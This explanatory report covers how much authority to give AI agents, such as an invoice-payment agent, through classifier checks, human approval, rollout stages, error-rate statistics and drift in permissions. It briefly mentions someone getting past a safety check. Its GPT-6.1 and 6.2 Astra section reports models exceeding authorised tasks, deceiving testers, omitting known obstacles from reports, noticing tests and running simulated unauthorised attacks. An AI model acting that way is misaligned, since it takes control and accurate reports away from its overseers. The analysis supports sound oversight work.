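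Caper cannot undo anything that leaves the sealed copy, so it cannot be used to test a real payment. But an accounts system can produce a draft that lists every change the payment would make to the order, the ledger and the supplier's balance. A reviewer can then judge those changes instead of guessing them from the agent's instruction.

Deliberate attempts to get past auto mode have had mixed results in tests. In an evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 attacks succeeded. But Collab365's *A Claude Code test exposes Auto Mode limits* relays a researcher's unconfirmed report, based on a small sample, that he got past the check in his own test setup.

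### The experiment with 1,053 testers

The alternative to a second model is often a person clicking "approve", so the two should be compared on the same actions. In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, worked with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour mattered, and approving the command did not run it.

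Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen at least 50 prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with the length of the session. Some of the decline among testers could be because those who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

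The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few selected cases might add more, but the experiment did not test that.

The 13.6% may well not hold in other settings. Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a deleted file would not have harmed them, and they knew less about what was normal. A finance director looking at her own company's bank account may be more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for a classifier to judge than the vague requests in the study by Ji and colleagues. That study has no figures for human reviewers.

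Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those with auto mode. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

The programmer Simon Willison accepted on his blog that auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But he noted that 11% of the dangerous commands got through, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He would prefer to set a fixed limit by running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. In October 2026, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps,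 although the published measurements cover only Claude Code.

### Approval fatigue

The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests, most of them harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of individual permission prompts, but that figure alone does not show whether they are careless. The planted command was a better test because the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

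Users reject 3% of single prompts but 39% of plans, perhaps because a plan describes the whole approach and a user can see if it solves the wrong problem. A prompt may show one technical command out of dozens, with no reminder of its purpose. However, these rates don't directly measure attention, because people also reject plans over matters of taste.

Fatigue can lead people to remove the check altogether. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company that adds prompts to make its agent safer may therefore reduce the number of actions that people review.

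### Automation bias

Even a rested reviewer may show automation bias. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two types. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of commission, a person follows the system's advice despite better evidence against it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave participants a simulated flying task, some with an automated aid that was usually right and some without one. People with the aid did worse at monitoring than people without it, and missed events that it didn't flag. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew were fully reliable, contradicted it.

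*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. People were most likely to over-rely on automation when other tasks competed for their attention, as they normally do for a manager who approves invoices between meetings. Most of this research predates language models. An agent that can write a fluent justification for a wrong payment may be harder to doubt than a warning light, but we cannot tell from these studies how much harder.

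In the invoice case, a reviewer would make an error of omission by approving the payment because the agent's summary did not mention that the email names no order. The reviewer would make an error of commission by reading the email and still approving the payment because the agent recommended it.

### Formal and real authority

Economics has an explanation for rubber-stamping that does not depend on tiredness or bias. In Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), a boss who knows too little about a case to judge it will usually accept a subordinate's proposal if their aims are close enough, which gives the subordinate the real authority.

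In a simplified version of their model, E is the chance that the manager studies a case well enough to find the best answer. The agent finds its own preferred answer with probability e, and α is the chance that this answer is also the best one for her. If the best answer is worth B, her expected benefit, before subtracting the effort of studying, is

EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Studying a case fully instead of accepting the proposal therefore gains her (1 − eα)B. Suppose the agent always has a proposal, 999 proposals in 1,000 are right, and £400 is at stake each time. Studying a proposal then gains 40p on average. If ten minutes of reading costs £5, two minutes costs £1, which is more than the gain, so it is sensible to approve each proposal, taken separately, without reading it. If one proposal in 20 were wrong, two minutes of reading would gain £20 on average.

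Reviewers have more reason to study each case when they are sent fewer harmless ones, because each case is then more likely to contain a problem. Telling them to pay more attention does not change that likelihood. If a manager receives 100 payments, studies 20 and approves the rest without studying them, she has formal authority over all 100, but the agent in effect decides 80. Where the law requires meaningful human involvement, her approvals may also fail to meet that requirement.

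Aghion and Tirole pointed out that a subordinate who expects the boss to be too busy to interfere has more reason to investigate and propose good ideas. This advantage probably does not carry over to an AI agent, which does not search the inbox more thoroughly when its manager is busy.

A manager's real authority may also shrink over time. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the analyst Fern Halper warns that reviewers may lose the knowledge they need because agents now do the junior work that people used to learn from. This is an opinion rather than a finding, but it fits the model, since a manager who understands less needs more time to study each case and will study fewer.

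### The review workload

A company can estimate in advance whether its reviewers will have time to exercise their authority. If an agent escalates 100 cases a day and each takes five minutes, reviewing them all takes 8 hours and 20 minutes. A reviewer with seven free hours can finish 84 cases. The other 16 wait, and after five days the backlog is 80 cases, almost another full day's work. To avoid a backlog, she would have to spend only about four minutes on each case, and less on days when she has meetings.

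Hurrying also reduces h, the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches. If h fell to 5%, as it did for testers after 50 prompts, asking would help so little that the threshold for acting alone when an error would cost £400 would drop from 98.75% to 75%.

The company can shorten the queue by keeping out cases that somebody has already decided. Suppose 30 of the 100 escalations concern differences of £10 or less, and another 40 concern increases that the approval register already allows. Fixed rules can settle all 70, which leaves the reviewer up to 14 minutes for each of the remaining 30.

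A second model can reduce the load further by reviewing actions in place of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which runs inside a sandbox, an area with restricted access to files and the internet. When Codex needs to do something outside those limits, a separate agent approves or denies the action. According to OpenAI, routine actions inside the sandbox run without this review, and switching the review on does not loosen the sandbox. This keeps the number of reviews small, but Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their tests happen inside the workspace, where this reviewer would not check actions.

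The accounts department's second model can usefully stop a payment that does not match the request, or send it to a person, but it should not be able to approve one above the fixed limit. Under the approval register, increases above 5% need the purchasing manager's approval, and a model's agreement cannot replace it.

### What an escalation message contains

The cases that remain need a person's judgement, and the message that brings them affects how well the person can use it. A request reading "Approve payment of £5,400? Yes/No" leaves out everything the purchasing manager needs to know. A better one would read:

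> Would you like to accept £5,400 on an order for £5,000, or pay £5,000 and dispute the other £400? No payment has gone out. The increase is 8% and the buyer can accept only up to 5%, so under the register the decision is yours. In the attached email, the supplier announces new prices but doesn't name an order. The buyer says the email covers this one, but there is no order amendment or signed price list. Accepting would also set the price for the next order, and a payment is hard to recover. Disputing may delay the next delivery. If you don't answer by Thursday, the decision goes to your deputy and the invoice stays unpaid. Under the contract, there is a £35 fee for payment after the 30th.

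The message starts with the decision and gives both options equal weight. To choose between them, the manager has to read enough to tell them apart, whereas she could press a single "approve" button without reading anything. The message also explains why the decision is hers, which gives her a chance to notice that the register is out of date.

The message should include the original evidence, the agent's description of it, and a list of what the agent failed to confirm, but not the record of every search. Wu and colleagues found something similar with a model as the reviewer. Their reports were 99.4% smaller than the full technical records, but harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7% when they removed the lines showing exactly what changed in each file. People may respond differently, but they also need to see the change itself.

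The last paragraph tells the manager what happens if she does nothing. It also gives the source of the deadline, so that she can tell whether it is a contract term or something a fraudster made up.

The example contains no recommendation. Including one would save time, but it would probably also influence how she reads the evidence, because of automation bias. For a £40 difference, the time saved probably justifies that risk. For a larger sum, the software could ask for her choice before showing the agent's, so that she can look again if they differ.

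## Moving the boundary as evidence comes in

When the accounts department writes its policy for the invoice agent, nobody knows how often the agent will be wrong about this company's invoices. The first version should therefore give the agent little authority, and the department can widen or narrow that authority as results arrive.

### Three stages of rollout

Companies usually extend an agent's authority in stages. At first the agent recommends and people decide. Next it acts alone on a small group of cases, and later it acts on every case within set limits while people audit a sample. TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy*, an opinion piece by an executive at the invoice-software company Basware, describes three similar levels, called Advisor, Collaborator and Operator. An agent moves up one process at a time, so a good record with invoices doesn't give it more authority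 in payroll. Utah's prescription pilot also worked in stages, with doctors reviewing the first renewals in each class of medicine.

| Stage | What the company learns | What it does not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recommends and a clerk decides | How often the two agree | What the agent does after acting, such as whether it repeats a payment whose result is unclear |
| The agent acts on a small group of cases | How many corrections, disputes and duplicate payments follow | How it handles cases outside the group |
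| The agent acts within limits and people audit a sample | Whether its error rate is changing | Which unaudited cases went wrong |

In the first stage, the clerk should record a decision before seeing the agent's proposal, because automation bias would otherwise inflate the agreement rate. In the second stage, starting with the simplest suppliers limits the harm but reveals little about the rest of the queue. A random sample of all invoices below a fixed amount is more representative and carries a modest risk.

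Audits in the third stage can easily miss a problem. If the agent handles 2,000 invoices a year and gets 1% wrong, it makes about 20 errors, but an audit of 100 random invoices has a 37% chance of finding none. Auditors will catch more of the expensive errors if they check every payment above a certain amount and sample the others.

The Basware executive warns against judging an agent by speed, because an agent can process invoices faster while causing more corrections and supplier disputes. He would measure accuracy and rework instead. Disputes can take weeks to arrive, so the department should not count an invoice as correctly handled on the day the agent pays it.

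### How many clean cases are enough

If an agent's error rate is e and its errors are independent, the chance of n cases without an error is (1 − e)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of e at which this chance falls to 5%. For small error rates, solving (1 − e)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

e ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean cases, the error rate could still be as high as 3%. The 98.75% threshold for a £400 error allows an error rate of 1.25%, so the agent needs 3/0.0125, or 240, clean cases. Showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

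One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the agent needs about 380 cases to meet the same threshold. Two errors raise the bound to about 6.3/n, so the agent needs about 500.

The test fails many agents that are good enough to act alone. An agent that is right 99% of the time is accurate enough for these invoices, but it has only a 9% chance of getting 240 in a row right. Restarting the count after each error until the agent gets 240 in a row right would let bad agents through. An agent with a 1.5% error rate, which is too high, would manage this after about 2,400 cases on average. The company should decide before it starts how many cases it will count and how many errors it will accept.

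The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share h of errors, the bound becomes 3/(hn), so the company would need 480 apparently clean cases instead of 240 if reviewers caught half the errors. If they caught only 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that the testers refused, it would need more than 1,700.

### Rare errors and hard cases

No realistic number of error-free payments can rule out a rare disaster. Suppose asking about a payment costs £5, and one payment in 10,000 goes wrong in a way that costs £1 million. The average loss from acting alone is £100 per payment, 20 times the cost of asking, yet there is a 74% chance that the error will not appear in the first 3,000 payments. Acting alone would be cheaper than asking only if the error rate were below one in 200,000. Demonstrating that would take 600,000 error-free payments, or 300 years at 2,000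 payments a year. A cap on payment size would protect the company sooner.

The department can learn something about rare cases by testing the agent on imitations. If one invoice in 1,000 is fraudulent, a year's work includes only about two frauds, but a clerk could write 60 imitations. If the agent stops all 60, it probably misses no more than about 5% of frauds like these, or at most one missed fraud in 20,000 invoices. This estimate depends on the imitations resembling real frauds and on the agent treating a test as it treats ordinary work.

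A large number of easy cases can also hide a lack of evidence about hard ones. Suppose a system has processed 300 invoices without error, of which 285 had one obvious matching order and 15 had conflicting price records. The upper bound on the error rate is 1% for the whole set but about 18% for the 15 with conflicts.

Escalation makes this imbalance worse. An agent that hands over the cases it finds hard builds its record only on the rest, so raising its payment limit or lowering its confidence threshold brings in cases unlike those it has settled. To prepare for such a change, the department can in effect keep the hard cases in the first stage by having the agent record what it would have done before it hands over each case, then comparing that with the person's decision.

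### The Bayesian delegation policy

A count of clean cases leads to one decision at the end of the trial. A Bayesian method revises its estimates as each new piece of evidence arrives, so authority can rise or fall at any time. Dixon's June 2026 policy for weighting an AI's recommendation against a validated alternative works this way. Dixon tested it on investment decisions. To set the AI's weight, α, the policy repeats five steps:

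1. Predict. It starts from its previous beliefs about the hidden state of the market, such as calm or falling, and adjusts them for how often markets move from one state to another.
2. Update. The AI reads prices and news and gives a probability for each state. The policy multiplies each predicted probability by the AI's figure, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
3. Measure the danger of relying on these beliefs. Dixon calls the measure Belief-at-Risk, BaR = H(1 + D)C. H is how evenly the beliefs are spread across the states, D is how far they have moved since the last step, and C is the average loss they imply.
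4. Choose α from a short list of options. The policy picks the one with the best expected return, now and later, after deducting penalties for risk, for intervening and for departing from the alternative. Another penalty is proportional to α × BaR, so uncertainty is costly only to the extent that the AI has authority.
5. Combine the two recommendations using α, act, and store the results for the next round.

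Suppose the policy has steadily put the chance of a falling market at 20%, and that markets stay in the same state 90% of the time. The predicted chance of a falling market at the next step is then 26%. If the AI now puts that chance at 70%, the updated belief is 0.7 × 0.26 / (0.7 × 0.26 + 0.3 × 0.74), or 45%. With a loss of 10% in a falling market and none in a calm one, BaR rises from 0.014 to 0.052. The penalty for giving the AI any given weight more than triples, which pushes α down.

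Dixon proves that, under certain assumptions, α never rises when BaR alone rises. Changing only the AI's stated confidence has no effect on α. In a simulated failure of an unstable AI, the warning signs appeared 398 steps before the worst losses. But across the simulations, the policy assigned the highest probability to the true state only 54.6% of the time.

The table gives average annual growth over 500 simulated runs for each kind of AI.

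| Quality of the AI | Alternative alone | AI alone | Weighted by the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Unstable | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Reliable throughout | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy works rather like insurance. It cut the average worst fall in the portfolio's value from 34.8% to 12.5% when the AI was unstable, but reduced annual growth by almost three percentage points when the AI was reliable.

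The policy beat simpler rules except when the AI persistently performed poorly, but the score used in that comparison penalised giving an AI authority at risky moments, which the policy was designed to avoid. On investment return relative to risk, the policy only tied with a rule that uses a fixed confidence threshold.

Dixon's replay of historical market data, using stored AI outputs, gives another reason to doubt the policy. As Dixon improved the quality of the AI's evidence, the policy gave that evidence more authority, as intended, raising α from 0.26 to 0.76. But the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 1.54 to −0.08. Dixon has not tested the policy on an AI system in live use.

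An accounts department can update its estimate of an agent's error rate by taking a weighted average of its initial estimate and the error rate it observes. Suppose its initial estimate is equivalent to having seen one error in 20 cases, and the agent may act without asking only when the estimate is 1.25% or lower. After n cases without an error, the estimate is 1/(20 + n), which reaches 1.25% when n is 60. If the next case is an error, the estimate roughly doubles to 2.5%, and the agent has to go back to asking until it has handled 140 cases in all with no further errors.

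This method requires 60 clean cases before granting authority, instead of 240, because it compares average costs, whereas the 3/n rule protects against a lucky run. The result depends heavily on the starting belief. A department that started with the same error rate but a firmer belief, as if it had already seen five errors in 100 cases, would need 300 clean cases.

### What should narrow the boundary

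The Basware executive says almost every deployment plan he sees describes how an agent gains authority, but very few describe how it loses any. If an Operator's accuracy declines, he would move it back to Collaborator or Advisor until its results improve.

An incident is the clearest reason to reduce an agent's authority. If the agent changes a supplier's bank details, which its policy prohibits, the company should withdraw its access at once because a control has failed. For ordinary errors, the company should set a threshold that the agent would rarely reach by chance. Suppose auditors check 100 invoices a month and the agent's usual error rate is 0.5%. They would find three or more errors in only about one month in 70, so three errors are a good reason to reduce the agent's authority. If the error rate had risen to 4%, they would find that many in about three months out of four.

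A change in inputs can justify narrowing the boundary before any error appears. The Basware executive points out that legitimate invoices look different in Germany and France, so the system's record with German suppliers is weak evidence of how well it will handle French ones. The department could send every invoice from a new supplier or country back to the first stage, and do the same with all invoices after it replaces its order system.

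When reviewers stop disagreeing with the agent, either the agent has improved or the reviewers have stopped reading. A company that assumes improvement could widen the boundary just when its evidence has become unreliable. It can check by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals to the review queue. If reviewers miss them, the company should discount the recent record and give each reviewer fewer cases.

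A new model or tool calls for new tests. The delegation policy that Arora and colleagues propose has a section on changes that covers version numbers, the results a new version must achieve, how to return to the old one, and how to respond to incidents. After a model upgrade, they would retest the limits of each authority tier and the conditions for escalation, as well as accuracy. In their hospital example, clinicians must also sign off on the new version. The policy is a specification that they have not tested in a working system.

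For the invoice agent, the department could keep a set of test cases with known correct responses. One might have a difference of £10.00, which the agent may pay, and another a difference of £10.01, which it must refer to a person. Others might include a price supported only by an email, or a payment with an unclear result. Each case needs several runs because an agent can respond differently to the same input. A new tool, such as one for sending messages, needs its own cases even if the agent has already written 2,000 good drafts.

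### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's recent models show why a track record does not automatically carry over from one version to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model, meaning the one that best followed users' intentions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its released version, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

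Later that month, OpenAI shelved the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal testing the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and reporting.

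Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less prone to "laziness" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. This trade-off is plausible because an agent that keeps trying after meeting an obstacle has more chances to find a forbidden way round it. Neither news report says how often the model acted without authorisation.

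Mint also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's test, so a model's good result on one test of staying within scope may not carry over to a different task.

According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI reports that it scored 5.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. In a safety assessment quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found the new models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

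A company that tested only the finished work would consider this upgrade an improvement. In the invoice case, the new model might ask the purchasing manager to approve £5,400 without mentioning that it had found no signed price list. The department should therefore retest the agent's messages as well as its actions. OpenAI also found more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra could recognise when it was being tested, so testing with imitation invoices may make the agent look safer than it is.

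Frequent upgrades limit how much evidence a company can collect on each model. About 11 weeks passed between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. At 2,000 invoices a year, the department would process about 400 in that time. If the model handled all of them correctly, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.75%, low enough for the £400 threshold but far above 0.1%. A company that switches to every new version on release will never collect 3,000 cases on one model. It could keep the old version longer and have the new one make recommendations on the same invoices until the new one has its own record.

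### Drift through standing permissions

The boundary can also move without anyone deciding to move it. For example, an agent asks to do something harmless, the user clicks "don't ask again", and the permission also covers later actions that the user never considered. Each permission may be reasonable on its own, but together they can make the written policy an inaccurate account of what the agent may do without asking.

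According to Anthropic's August 2026 post, 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had a standing rule in June, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% of users allowed every command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is almost the same because the agent can write a program to do nearly anything. In all, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

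These figures come from a post that promotes auto mode as the alternative, and they cover people who mostly write software. They show what the rules allowed, not what agents did. Still, they are consistent with the rise in automatic approval among experienced users, and the same thing could plausibly happen in accounts.

Suppose a manager gives the invoice agent standing permission to pay differences of up to £100 for a dozen regular suppliers, and these payments are exempt from its £10 limit and monthly cap. If those suppliers send 1,000 invoices a year, the agent can pay up to another £100,000 in unreviewed differences. The £10 limit is still in the policy document, so an auditor who reads only that document will believe it applies to these suppliers.

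Old permissions can also take effect again. While Claude Code's auto mode is on, it ignores the broadest permission rules because they would let commands skip the classifier, but it does not delete them. Someone who leaves auto mode to review actions personally may find that an old rule lets Python commands run without any check.

A supplier can also move the boundary. In August, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which changed how actions were checked for teams on the affected plans that had never chosen a setting. Administrators can lock the setting for everyone and add rules that block certain actions even when a user requests them.

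To detect drift, the accounts department has to compare the policy with the permissions in force in the payment system, and count the payments that went out without review. It can limit drift by giving every standing permission an owner, a maximum amount and an expiry date. Some permissions will prove sensible. If managers keep allowing the agent to pay £40 differences for the same suppliers, the £10 limit may be too low. The department can audit a sample of those payments before deciding whether to raise the limit.
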